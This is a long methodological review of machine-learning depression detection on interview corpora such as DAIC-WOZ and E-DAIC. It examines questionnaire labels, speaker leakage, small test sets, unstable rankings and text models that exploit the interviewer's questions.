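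The cutoff also splits the group a clinician would call depressed. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* uses data from the same 44,503 people and reports a median score of 13 for those with major depression, at least a quarter of whom scored 9 or less. Among people without major depression, the median was 3 and three quarters scored 6 or less.

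A cut-off of 10 is a reasonable convention, but small samples don't reliably show which cut-off is best. The typical study in that database had 194 people, about as many as DAIC-WOZ, and the best-performing cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across studies. Negeri and colleagues see no clinical reason to prefer the cut-off with the highest combined sensitivity and specificity. A service with few clinicians might choose 15, which raises specificity to 0.96 but misses nearly half of the people with depression.

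Researchers can instead predict the total score or report results at several cut-offs. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* reports results at cut-offs of 8, 17 and 24 for PDCH, a corpus with Hamilton scale ratings.

### Trauma, anxiety and general distress

A high PHQ-8 score can come from something other than depression. This matters in E-DAIC, where about as many people screened positive for PTSD as for depression. E-DAIC measures PTSD with the PCL-C, a 17-question checklist scored from 17 to 85. *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning* (2023) uses 44 as the cut-off for probable PTSD.

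*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) compared the wording of the two questionnaires and found near-duplicate questions on sleep, concentration and loss of interest. A veteran with PTSD who sleeps badly, can't concentrate and feels tired, each nearly every day, scores 9 points for depression. Being restless on several days brings the total to 10, so the veteran counts as depressed without reporting either low mood or loss of interest, although a diagnosis of major depression requires at least one of the two.

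Anxiety overlaps with depression even more visibly. In another speech corpus, *Depression and Anxiety Prediction Using Deep Language Models and Transfer Learning* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.80 between self-reported depression and anxiety scores. About 25% of sessions were positive for each condition and 18.5% for both, compared with the roughly 6% expected if the conditions were unrelated. Roughly three quarters of the sessions labeled depressed were therefore also labeled anxious.

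Lin also tested whether speech can distinguish one symptom from another. A language model judged whether each participant's interview answers supported or contradicted a statement of each of the 25 symptoms on the PHQ-8 and PCL-C questionnaires. The general level of distress in these ratings correlated with the level in the participants' questionnaire answers at 0.49 in DAIC-WOZ and 0.60 in the 86 software-run interviews. But ratings for a particular symptom correlated only slightly more with questionnaire answers on that symptom than with answers on others, by an average of 0.038 in DAIC-WOZ and 0.005 in the software-run interviews.

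A model trained on these interviews may therefore mostly be detecting distress. That still has some value, since the model's PHQ-8 score correlated with participants' real totals at 0.54 and 0.57, and the correlation disappeared when Lin paired people with someone else's answers. The method may partly explain the failure to separate symptoms, because Lin used small models on short answers, typically 12 words in the first sample and 8 in the second. Larger models may use context better.

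### Do women and men answer alike?

If women report symptoms more readily than men, a woman and a man with equally severe depression will get different scores on the same questionnaire. Psychologists say a questionnaire has measurement invariance when this doesn't happen.

The best evidence on sex differences again comes from Negeri and colleagues. Sensitivity did not depend on sex, but specificity was higher for men by 0 to 10 percentage points (median 3), depending on the cut-off and interview. Non-depressed women are therefore slightly more likely than non-depressed men to get a positive result. Against semi-structured interviews, the best cut-off was 11 for women and 9 for men. Using separate cut-offs would improve combined accuracy by only 1–2 points, and Negeri and colleagues advise against it in practice.

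One possible explanation is that women over-report symptoms. Another is that women without depression have more tiredness or poor sleep and report it accurately. The comparison could also miss a reporting difference, because a man who plays down his low mood on a form may do the same with an interviewer, and the two results would then agree.

Some sources hold that the questionnaire works equally well across groups, but they do little to settle whether this is true for women and men. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA*, a study of people with both insomnia and sleep apnoea, states in describing its methods that PHQ-9 performance does not vary significantly between major sociodemographic groups in the United States. *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries* cites earlier work establishing the measurement equivalence of the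 PHQ-8 in a European health survey. Equivalence between countries or languages would not imply equivalence between women and men. The small difference in the meta-analysis is a stronger reason to treat women's and men's scores alike.

Even a small difference in the questionnaire's accuracy between women and men can create a bias that a fairness test based on its labels would miss. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are screened, with 300 in each group depressed, and the questionnaire has a sensitivity of 0.85 for both but a specificity of 0.84 for women and 0.87 for men. It will wrongly label 112 women and 91 men as depressed. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would show no errors for either group when tested against them, but would still wrongly flag 21 more women than men. With specificities of 0.80 and 0.90, the widest gap in the meta-analysis, it would wrongly flag 140 women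 and 70 men.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, try to build a model that relies on "authentic acoustic pathological features" instead of gender. They measure its accuracy and fairness against PHQ-8 labels, so their results, like any fairness result on DAIC-WOZ, cannot show whether the model treats women and men with the same diagnosis equally.

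### One voice model, two questionnaires

*Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the choice of questionnaire may matter. The participants were 390 women in the United States, recruited through an online survey panel. They were aged 18 to 45, about 22 weeks pregnant, and had no current suicidal thoughts. Each made four recordings: a sound check, a minute about the pregnancy, two minutes of reading aloud and a minute on another topic. In the same session they filled in the PHQ-8 and a nine-item version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which focuses more on feelings and less on the body.

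The researchers then ran a voice model, Kintsugi's Depression/Anxiety Model, without retraining it. Its developers had trained it on about 863 hours of calls from some 35,000 people. The comparison covered the 136 women whose recordings were long enough and who passed the study's other checks.

| Label | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8, 10 or more | 0.510 | 0.411–0.609 |
| Modified Edinburgh scale, 10 or more | 0.645 | 0.541–0.744 |

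The women, recordings and model were the same in both rows. The difference was 0.135, with a confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.248. On DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, both labelled with the PHQ-8, the model scored 0.706 and 0.708. At least 133 of the 219 E-DAIC participants in the study must also be in DAIC-WOZ, so these two results are not independent.

Wiley and colleagues suggest that pregnancy itself changes sleep, appetite and energy, which raises PHQ-8 scores for reasons unrelated to mood. The item-level results fit this explanation loosely. The model's score correlated with the Edinburgh items on crying (0.26), sadness (0.21) and feeling overwhelmed (0.20), while its highest correlation with any PHQ-8 item was 0.11, for fatigue. Only the correlation with crying remained significant after correction for the 17 tests. The model's score also did not track the Edinburgh items on loss of enjoyment,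 which is a central symptom of depression and not a side effect of pregnancy.

The result needs replication. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and they did not adjust its P value of 0.02 for multiple testing. They also removed the suicide question from the Edinburgh scale and replaced its specific answer options with a generic set, so its usual cut-offs may not apply. No clinician interviewed the women. The panel was also unusual, since 56% of the main sample of 316 screened positive on the PHQ-8 and 74% on the Edinburgh scale, when about 21% would be typical in pregnancy. Because the two cut-offs classed such different shares of the women as positive, some of the gap in AUROC may come from the cut-offs rather than the questions.

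The team's own model did worse, scoring 0.494 on the preregistered PHQ-8 outcome. They trained it on the 316 women, using acoustic features of the reading passage and data about each woman's neighbourhood. None of the 16 combinations of speech task and label beat chance after correction. An acoustic-only version scored 0.505 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.478 on E-DAIC. Changing the questionnaire did not fix this model's poor performance, so a poor label is only part of the problem.

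### The case for predicting a questionnaire

The PHQ-9 questionnaire is the most common depression screening tool in general practice, and a model that predicted its scores well from speech could help find people who never fill it in. Kang and colleagues describe their task as screening throughout, and Wiley and colleagues defend using a single self-report score as the outcome because perinatal screening does the same in practice. On this view, the label doesn't need to be a diagnosis, as long as a clinician follows up each positive result.

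I find this a convincing defence of the research goal, but it assumes that screening helps. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening for depression, while its Canadian counterpart and the UK National Screening Committee do not. Negeri and colleagues know of only one trial that randomly assigned people to screening or no screening and used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9. It found no benefit, but fewer than 40 people in each screened group had a positive result, which is too few to establish whether screening helps.

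A speech model adds its own errors to those of the questionnaire. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 against PHQ-8 labels has a Youden's J of 0.50. If the labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 against a diagnosis, and the two sets of errors are independent, the detector's sensitivity to diagnosed depression is about 0.63 and its specificity about 0.73. Its J falls to 0.35, half the questionnaire's 0.70. The loss would be smaller if the model could detect from speech depression that people don't report on the form, but testing this requires recordings from people who have also had a diagnostic interview.

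## How far can the published accuracy figures be trusted?

That calculation used invented accuracy figures. Published ones for DAIC-WOZ are often much higher. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite two speech systems with accuracies of 93.9% and 96.5%. But Kang and colleagues report that recent speech models have had F1 scores between the mid-0.50s and the high 0.60s on held-out test sets. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but that hardly explains such a wide gap. Some studies test their models on people whose voices are also in the training data, and nearly all test on too few people to measure performance precisely.

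### Recognising the speaker instead of the depression

Speaker leakage occurs when recordings of the same person end up in both the training and the evaluation data. It usually starts when researchers cut each interview into short segments and give every segment the label of the whole interview. They do this because a neural network needs many examples and DAIC-WOZ has only 189 interviews. Yeh and colleagues joined every five consecutive participant utterances and got 6,545 segments, about 35 per person.

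It is a mistake to cut the recordings into segments and then divide the segments at random between training and test sets. If a fifth of them go into the test set, a typical test segment has 28 others from the same person in the training data, all with the same label. A model can then score well by learning which label goes with each of the 189 voices, which doesn't help it assess a new patient.

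To measure the effect, Yeh and colleagues randomly chose 38 speakers and divided each one's segments in half. One half, 714 segments in total, became the test set. They then built two training sets of 5,117 segments each. The first came entirely from the other 151 speakers. The second was the same, except that the remaining 714 segments from the 38 test speakers replaced 714 of the originals. Since the test set and the amount of training data were the same, only training on the test speakers' voices could make a difference. They also measured how often each model correctly identified which of the 38 people was speaking, where chance is 2.6%.

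| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.1% | 76.8% | 95.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 62.4% | 94.8% | 67.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 using all layers, fine-tuned | 70.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 66.6% | 96.5% | 88.7% |
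| XLS-R plus eGeMAPS, fine-tuned | 58.7% | 67.0% | 4.6% |

The fine-tuned wav2vec model fell from 97.65% to 58.74% when the speakers were new. Even 58.74% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing would score about 55%. One XLS-R variant had an accuracy of 54.76% and an F1 of 0.7077, which is exactly what a model gets by giving all 714 segments the same label. (A true macro-F1 for such a model would be 0.35, so the F1 column in the paper is not always macro-F1, and the accuracies are safer to quote.)

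Adversarial training is meant to remove information about the speaker's identity from the model's internal features. A second classifier predicts the speaker from those features, and training adjusts the network so that this classifier fails while the depression classifier still succeeds. After this training, the fine-tuned model still identified two thirds of the speakers correctly, and its accuracy on new speakers rose by only a little, less than four points. For the version that uses all layers, it fell by about the same amount.

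Yeh and colleagues conclude that models that identify speakers better also detect depression more accurately. This is broadly right, but the frozen model identified speakers best of the six in the table and reached only 77% depression accuracy on familiar voices. High accuracy apparently also requires enough adjustable parameters to attach a label to each voice, which fine-tuning provides.

The experiment used one random division of the speakers and gave no confidence intervals, and 714 segments from 38 people carry far less information than 714 separate people would. The 70.3% on new speakers could therefore reflect a real signal or a lucky split. The models also judged each segment alone, whereas a practical detector would combine everything a person says.

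One possible defence of overlapping speakers is that a clinic may already hold recordings of a returning patient. Yeh and colleagues describe their second training set as a simulation of this "repeated diagnosis". But DAIC-WOZ has one interview per person, so nobody's label can change between training and test. Clinicians reassess patients to find out whether they have got better or worse, and a model that has memorised a patient's voice would tend to produce the same result as before.

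The problem also affects non-English data. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) found that leakage raised F1 by 0.23 on MODMA, the Chinese corpus of 52 people. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) reports a related finding for the rhythm and melody of speech.

### How common is leakage?

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, searched for every paper up to September 2025 that mentions DAIC-WOZ and reports a mean absolute error. They assessed the quality of 66 papers and judged that only five gave enough detail for someone else to rebuild the experiment. Among the 66:

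- 54 (81.8%) relied on a single training run.
- 20 (30.3%) reported a result on a held-out test set.
- 28 (42.4%) gave the model the interviewer's words as well as the participant's, which can open a shortcut to the label.
- 10 (15.2%) had public code.
- 6 (9.1%) had speaker leakage, and another 16 (24.2%) described their data too vaguely to tell.

Danylenko and Unold write in their discussion that 30.3% of papers relied on the validation set alone. But their results individually list the 20 papers with test scores, so 30.3% is almost certainly the share that reported test scores.

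The standard for reproducibility was strict, and papers failed if they left out details such as the learning rate or the rule for stopping training. Those omissions don't make a result wrong. Leakage, which does, could affect anywhere from 9% to 33% of these papers, depending on how many of the 16 unclear ones have it. All five reproducible papers used the official split and kept each participant in one set.

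In a second audit, *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate. They re-examined 25 speech studies from an earlier systematic review, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ, and classed 12 of the 25 (48%) as having leakage or being at high risk of it. For eight of these (32% of the 25), they point to a specific overlap between the sets, such as published code that puts the same speakers in both. The evidence for the other four is weaker. Two had training and validation curves that matched "suspiciously", one had cut its audio into segments that "likely" ended up in different sets, and one was about speaker identity.

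Leakage also doesn't explain well which studies in this audit scored highly. From the figures Sha and colleagues tabulate, the average Youden's J is 0.57 for the 12 suspect studies and 0.56 for the other 13. Three of the four highest scores came from suspect studies, but the highest, 0.95, came from a study with no evidence of leakage. Some authors may have leaked data without describing it. Others may have tuned their models to a small test set, or used easier recordings. A paper may therefore be unsound even if nobody has found a leak in it.

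Merging corpora can also put the same interviews in both the training and test sets. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a review of 123 publications, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues list a 2023 study by Sood that combined DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and EATD, a Chinese corpus of 162 people. The combined set had 626 participants, which is exactly the sum of the three corpora (189 + 275 + 162). E-DAIC already contains the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ, so they seem to be in the data twice. The sizes of the training, development and test sets (399, 108 and 119) match the official splits of both English corpora plus an 80/10/10 split of the Chinese one. If Sood split the data this way, all 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews were also in the training or development set. The study's accuracy was 0.90.

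Sha and colleagues demonstrated leakage with a much simpler method than a neural network. They used recordings from Bridge2AI, a North American voice dataset, in which everyone read the same passage. They cut each recording in half and reduced each half to 60 averaged measurements of timbre. For each test half, a nearest-neighbour classifier found the five most similar training halves and took a majority vote of their labels.

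| Training data | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people only | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Could include the other half of the same recording | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

The extra performance comes from matching a recording to itself, through either the voice or the microphone and room. The gain is probably modest because the matching half of the recording has only one vote in five. Accuracy rose by just two points while sensitivity rose by 18, so most of the effect does not show up in the accuracy figure.

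### What an average error of five points can hide

Danylenko and Unold tested how leakage affects estimates of depression severity. They held back 20% of the DAIC-WOZ participants as a test set and used the rest for five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. In each round, they split the data into five parts and validated on each part in turn after training on the other four. They did this twice, once splitting by participant and once by utterance. Splitting by utterance allowed the same person's speech to appear in both the training and validation data, but no test participant appeared in either.

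The results for their audio model are below. R² measures how much of the variation in PHQ-8 scores a model accounts for.

| | Validation error (MAE) | Validation R² | Test error (MAE) | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by participant | 4.98 | −0.25 | 5.00 | −0.06 |
| Divided by utterance (leakage) | 3.60 | 0.26 | 5.37 | −0.25 |
| Predicting the training average for everyone | | | 5.15 | −0.10 |

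Leakage made the model's validation error much lower but its error on new people higher. A group that reported only the validation error would have published 3.60, which is competitive with the best severity estimates on this corpus. The leaking model also trained for longer, because the researchers stopped training only when validation error stopped improving, and it kept improving as the model learned the speakers.

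Leakage affected text less. Dividing the data by utterance reduced the text model's validation error from 4.76 to 4.51, which could be due to chance, and made no difference on the test set. For audio and text combined, the validation error fell from 4.90 to 4.06. Text was probably less affected because a speaker's words change more from one answer to the next than their voice does.

An average error of five points on a 24-point scale may sound tolerable, but R² shows why it isn't. The formula is

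R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average score).

A perfect model scores 1, a model that predicts the group's average for everyone scores 0, and a model with larger squared errors than that scores below 0.

A model can get a respectable MAE on DAIC-WOZ by guessing low, because most participants have low scores. Suppose five people have PHQ-8 totals of 0, 2, 4, 9 and 20, and a model predicts 2, 4, 5, 6 and 3. Its errors are 2, 2, 1, 3 and 17 points, so its MAE is 5.0, compared with 6.0 for predicting the average of 7 for everyone. But its squared errors add up to 307, against 256 for the constant prediction, so its R² is −0.20. The model did well on the four people with low or moderate scores but missed the one who was severely depressed.

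Danylenko and Unold report that only 4 of the 66 papers gave an R². The five reproducible papers had validation errors from 3.76 to 5.51 and test errors from 3.66 to 5.42. The highest error in each range is worse than the 4.74 that Valstar and colleagues calculated for predicting the average on the training and development sets. The lowest errors all came from models whose input included Ellie's questions.

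Danylenko and Unold slightly overstate their result when they write that, without leakage, their models consistently did worse than a simple mean predictor. On the test set, their audio model had an MAE of 5.00, against 5.15 for predicting the training average. An R² of zero is harder to reach than it appears, because it is the score for predicting the test group's own average, which no real predictor knows. Still, an improvement of 0.15 points is too small to be useful in practice.

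Their set-up may also have been too hard. They gave each utterance the PHQ-8 total for the whole interview, so a model had to predict the same score from an answer about travel as from one about sleep. They suggest that severity is better estimated from complete interviews. Tang and colleagues used complete interviews from E-DAIC, and the errors of their fused system correspond to an R² of roughly 0.6, so the interviews contain usable information about severity.

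### Fourteen depressed people

Even without leakage, sensitivity estimates from the official DAIC-WOZ test set are imprecise because it contains only 14 depressed people. A detector that finds 10 of them has a sensitivity of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 88%, so it could be missing anywhere from one in eight depressed people to more than half. Each person moves the figure by seven percentage points. To narrow the interval to about ten points either side, researchers would need some 80 depressed people in the test set. With the same proportion of depressed people, they would have to test about 265 people, more than DAIC-WOZ has altogether.

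The development set, which most papers use instead, has only 12. Kang and colleagues trace this custom to the years when the test labels were secret. They followed it themselves but also published test scores, and their macro-F1 results show how much the choice matters:

| Model | Development set (95% interval) | Test set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.673 (0.498–0.818) | 0.545 (0.392–0.681) |
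| Words | 0.690 (0.517–0.833) | 0.631 (0.474–0.769) |
| Conversational timing | 0.746 (0.581–0.879) | 0.631 (0.472–0.771) |
| Fused | 0.804 (0.643–0.935) | 0.669 (0.509–0.806) |

All four models scored lower on the test set than on the development set, and the fused system, which used tuned weights, dropped the most. When the researchers simply averaged the probabilities from words and timing, the scores were 0.738 on the development set and 0.650 on the test set. Tuning the weights therefore added 0.066 on the development set but only 0.019 on the test set, so most of the apparent benefit didn't carry over to new people.

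The fused system's test-set advantage over the words-only model, 0.669 against 0.631, also depends on very few people. Compared with the words-only model, the fused system changed 18 of the 45 decisions, correcting ten and getting eight wrong. Compared with the timing-only model, it changed two decisions and corrected both. In each comparison it classified only two more people correctly, so Kang and colleagues are right to call their rankings indicative.

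The fused system probably performs better than chance. The lower end of its interval is a macro-F1 of 0.509, while tossing a coin would give about 0.48 on average. But the interval is too wide to tell whether the system's performance is mediocre or good.

Results also depend on the random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and often how the data are shuffled or divided. Kang and colleagues' text-only model averaged 0.604 on the test set over three seeds, and their audio model averaged 0.506 over six. In both cases, the version used in the main comparison scored somewhat above the average. Across 50 seeds, the accuracy of Sha and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, though changing the seed also changed which people were in the test set. Only one of the 25 studies they audited used more than one seed. This can inflate published figures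 without any dishonesty, because a researcher who happens to get 0.76 is more likely to write it up than one who gets 0.50.

The same selection happens between research groups. If 73 detectors, each right about 70% of people in the long run, were tested on the 47-person test set and made their mistakes independently, luck alone would raise the best score to about 85% on average. Real detectors tend to fail on the same difficult people, which reduces the effect, but a record score on a small and heavily used test set will usually overstate the system's accuracy.

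### Testing on everyone, and the trouble with rankings

Researchers can make fuller use of a small corpus with leave-one-out evaluation. They train a model on everyone except one participant, predict that participant's label, and repeat the process for every other participant. The final score covers the whole corpus, and no model is tested on a person whose data was used to train it.

In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke did this with all 275 people in E-DAIC. Their model combined embeddings of the participant's words with a probability of depression from gpt-oss-120b, an open language model that was given the full conversation. The model also used a few measurements of each turn, such as its length and the gap before it.

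| Input | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Depressed people found (of 86) | False alarms (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's words | 0.621 | 0.647 | 43 | 48 |
| Language model's probability | 0.686 | 0.825 | 58 | 51 |
| Both | 0.723 | 0.768 | 54 | 34 |

The combined macro-F1 of 0.723 was the highest that Ishikawa and Duke knew of under this procedure. It corresponds to a sensitivity of 63%, a specificity of 82% and a Youden's J of 0.45. With 86 depressed people instead of 14, the interval for sensitivity is about 52% to 72%, half as wide as in the DAIC-WOZ example.

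The language model alone ranked people better than the combined system did, even though it had not been trained on the interviews' labels. The combined system scored higher on macro-F1 because it raised fewer false alarms, so which system is better depends on the measure. Ishikawa and Duke argue that the language model cannot learn a shortcut from Ellie's questions, since it was not trained on these labels and passes on a single number. But its input still contains those questions, including any follow-up about a past diagnosis.

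Leave-one-out testing requires training 275 models, which is slow and a serious obstacle for large networks. A group that keeps adjusting its design until the leave-one-out score improves will still overfit to the corpus. The procedure also can't measure how well a detector would work on people recruited in another way.

Ishikawa and Duke then asked whether researchers can use the official 56-person E-DAIC test set to identify the best of several systems. They built 96 systems from eight combinations of audio, video, text and language-model scores, two ways of summarising a person's turns, and six standard classifiers. They ranked all 96 twice, first by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set and then on the test set.

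The system that ranked first in cross-validation came twentieth on the test set, and the test-set winner had ranked forty-first in cross-validation. No system made the top three in both. When Ishikawa and Duke resampled the 56 test participants 4,000 times to simulate slightly different test sets, the test-set winner stayed first in only 32.3% of the resamples, and its rank varied from 1 to about 19.

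The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70, and about three quarters of all pairwise comparisons came out the same way, so the official split can usually separate a strong system from a weak one, though it can't reliably separate first place from fifteenth. Besides small samples, differences in how the interviews were run could also explain some of the changes in rank, since a system that suits the operator-run interviews may not suit the test set, where software ran all of them.

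In a typical paper, an improvement of two or three points over the previous best system is very weak evidence that the new method is better. The evidence would be stronger if the paper showed the improvement on several different splits, tested both systems on the same people in each split, and gave a confidence interval for the difference.

### Pooled results

Pooling studies in a meta-analysis helps with small samples but does not correct errors that the studies share. In their November 2025 preprint, Fisher and colleagues pooled studies of text-based detectors and reported an accuracy of 0.80 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.83) across 43 studies. For the 16 studies that allowed the calculation, balanced accuracy was 0.71 (0.63 to 0.78), equivalent to a Youden's J of 0.42. The two figures come from different sets of studies, but the gap suggests that ordinary accuracy may overstate performance,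 since a model can raise it by predicting the larger class more often.

A model can have high accuracy and still miss most cases of depression. De Hond and colleagues (2024) looked for depression in emails from cancer patients, and their model was 92.5% accurate. But only 127 of the 4,070 patients were depressed, so a model that flagged nobody would have been about 97% accurate. Their model's sensitivity, the share of depressed patients it found, was 13%. On DAIC-WOZ, a 2019 system by Chlasta and colleagues had an accuracy of 78% and a sensitivity of 14%, according to the audit by Sha and colleagues.

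Fisher and colleagues sensibly allowed each dataset only one entry in the pooled estimates, so the same few hundred people could not dominate, even though more than half of the results they found (73 of 129) came from the DAIC corpora. They also excluded studies without any validation. However, they used the best model from each paper, which favours lucky results, and they didn't require training and test data to come from different people. In one included study, by Ren and colleagues, each of 94 therapy clients contributed three observations to the training set and one to the test set. The model's accuracy was only 0.60, so this overlap doesn't guarantee a high score.

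Statistical tests found no sign of publication bias, but these tests look for patterns such as missing small studies with poor results and can't detect a flaw that raises scores throughout a field.

The spread of results on DAIC-WOZ is a reason for suspicion. Some studies sort participants into five severity levels instead of two classes. For this task, Fisher and colleagues' table lists an accuracy of 97% for a 2023 system by Mao and colleagues, and the equivalent of 43% for one by Milintsevich and colleagues from the same year. The Milintsevich paper is one of the five that Danylenko and Unold found reproducible. A better network is unlikely to explain a 54-point difference on the same interviews. It is more plausible that the two groups divided or scored the data differently.

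*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) pooled the highest accuracy from each study. *A multimodal feature fusion model integrating voice acoustic features*, a study of postpartum depression, quotes the results from 105 studies as an accuracy of 0.81, a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.83. No single detector could produce all three figures on one group of people, because accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, and 0.81 is below both. The figures must come from different sets of studies or models, so together they do not describe a typical system. Taken at face value, the sensitivity and specificity give a Youden's J of 0.67, well above any result from the stricter tests on DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC.

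Balanced accuracy is a better basis for comparison, and the more careful estimates of it are close together. Kang and colleagues reported 0.67 on the DAIC-WOZ test set, and Ishikawa and Duke reported 0.72 on all of E-DAIC. The pooled figure for text is 0.71. It is therefore reasonable to expect about 0.7 for a new person from the same kind of sample, where guessing gives 0.5. A paper that reports 0.95 on these corpora should show exactly how it kept the speakers in its training data out of its test data.

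## Do text models read the participant or the interviewer's script?

Keeping each speaker in one set stops a model from memorising voices, but a model can still use the interviewer's questions as a shortcut. Many text systems use Ellie's side of the conversation as well as the participant's, and Ellie's questions depend on what the participant has just said.

Interview 381, from the DAIC-WOZ development set, shows how the interviewer's questions can reveal the label. In a passage reproduced by Burdisso and colleagues, the interviewer, Ellie, asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. She can ask anyone that, but her next question, how long ago the diagnosis was, only makes sense after a "yes". The participant talks about missing school at around the age of ten and seeing a therapist, a psychologist and then a psychiatrist. Ellie asks whether they still go to therapy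 and, when they say they stopped as a teenager, asks why. A reader who saw only Ellie's lines would still know about the diagnosis. A model trained on those lines classified this participant using only four questions from the passage.

This shortcut relies on a person's history of depression, but the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks. Someone who has fully recovered from childhood depression could get the same four questions. The shortcut works on average because people who have been depressed before are more likely to be depressed now.

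### Models that never see the participant's words

Burdisso and colleagues trained a Longformer, which is a language model designed for long documents, and a graph network, which links interviews to the words in them and gives each word a probability of indicating depression. They trained one version of each model on only the participant's answers and another on only Ellie's prompts. The table shows results on the 35 development interviews. The error counts are inferred from the published F1 scores.

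| Model | Text used | Macro-F1 | Wrong decisions (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 4 |
| Graph network | Both versions must flag the person | 0.90 | 3 |

The last row shows a deliberate attempt to exploit the shortcut. Its score of 0.90 was then the highest reported on this set with text alone. The same method did not help the Longformer, which scored 0.79 when both versions had to agree.

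The advantage of using Ellie's questions over the participants' answers is four people for the Longformer and one for the graph network. Burdisso and colleagues also ran 100 trials to find the settings with the highest macro-F1, apparently on these same 35 interviews, so their scores are probably inflated in the same way as those they criticise. The results still show that Ellie's questions carry information about the label, but they are weak evidence that the questions carry more than the answers.

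The signal's position in the interview is more persuasive evidence. Interviews start with neutral questions to build rapport, move on to symptoms and past events, and end with lighter questions. A Longformer trained on the first half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.60, while one trained on the second half scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. For the participant's answers, the two halves scored 0.67 and 0.73. The graph network showed the same pattern. In almost all the interviews with depressed participants, the words it had learned from Ellie clustered in one stretch after the midpoint, while those it had learned from participants were scattered throughout.

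Earlier studies attributed the benefit of adding Ellie's turns to useful context. This is reasonable, because an answer like "yes" or "not really" means nothing without its question. In the comparison by Burdisso and colleagues, earlier text systems scored between 0.60 and 0.84 with the participant's words alone and between 0.77 and 0.86 with both sides. But better context and a shortcut would both raise the score, so the scores cannot be used to tell which one is responsible.

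Deleting Ellie's turns does not completely remove the problem, because a participant who says they haven't been to therapy since they were a teenager gives the same information as her question. The conversational timing features that Kang and colleagues use may also reflect the operator's choices, since a follow-up question changes the pattern of turns.

### Other corpora and the test sets

Watawana and colleagues, who include Burdisso, repeated the comparison on three corpora. One was ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of whom a psychiatrist had diagnosed with depression. The 52 controls were similar in gender, age and education, and the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The macro-F1 scores below are averages over five folds for ANDROIDS and development-set results for the other two.

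| Corpus | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | Graph network, participant | Graph network, interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The ANDROIDS result is hard to explain with the mechanism from interview 381, because the graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week, none of which obviously follows from an admission of depression. The recordings come from mental-health centres, so the interviewers may have known which participants were patients and spoken to them differently. Alternatively, some of the participants' words may have ended up in the interviewers' transcripts, which Watawana and colleagues made by cutting the audio at the marked turn boundaries and running a speech recogniser on the pieces. They acknowledge that such errors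 could affect the comparison. Either way, a score of 0.98 from the transcripts of an interviewer who barely speaks is a reason to distrust high scores on this corpus.

On DAIC-WOZ, the Longformer's gap shrank from 12 points in the 2024 paper to two points, a difference of one person, in the 2026 paper. Both papers used the same interviews, so much of the first gap may have come from the choice of settings.

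The test results weaken the case further. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the graph network scored 0.62 with Ellie's prompts and 0.59 with the participant's answers, far below its development scores of 0.88 and 0.85. The Longformer's result reversed, with 0.53 for Ellie and 0.68 for the participant. Judging by its F1 scores, the participant version found seven of the 14 depressed people and the Ellie version found three. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that considers meaning may be less prone to the shortcut. Chance could also explain the reversal, since the two versions differ by only four errors in 47 decisions.

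On the E-DAIC test set, the interviewer version of the Longformer again scored higher than the participant version, 0.56 to 0.40. This difference means very little, because both versions made more errors than flagging nobody as depressed, which would have misclassified 21 of the 56 people. The interviewer version misclassified 23 and the participant version 29.

Software ran all of those test interviews, and it can choose its next question based on an answer, just as a hidden operator can. In the E-DAIC examples that Watawana and colleagues published, Ellie asks a participant who is in therapy whether it is useful, and asks one who is not why they stopped. The graph network relied mainly on the two questions about therapy and one about coping. Errors in the automatic transcripts of Ellie's lines make these patterns harder to measure.

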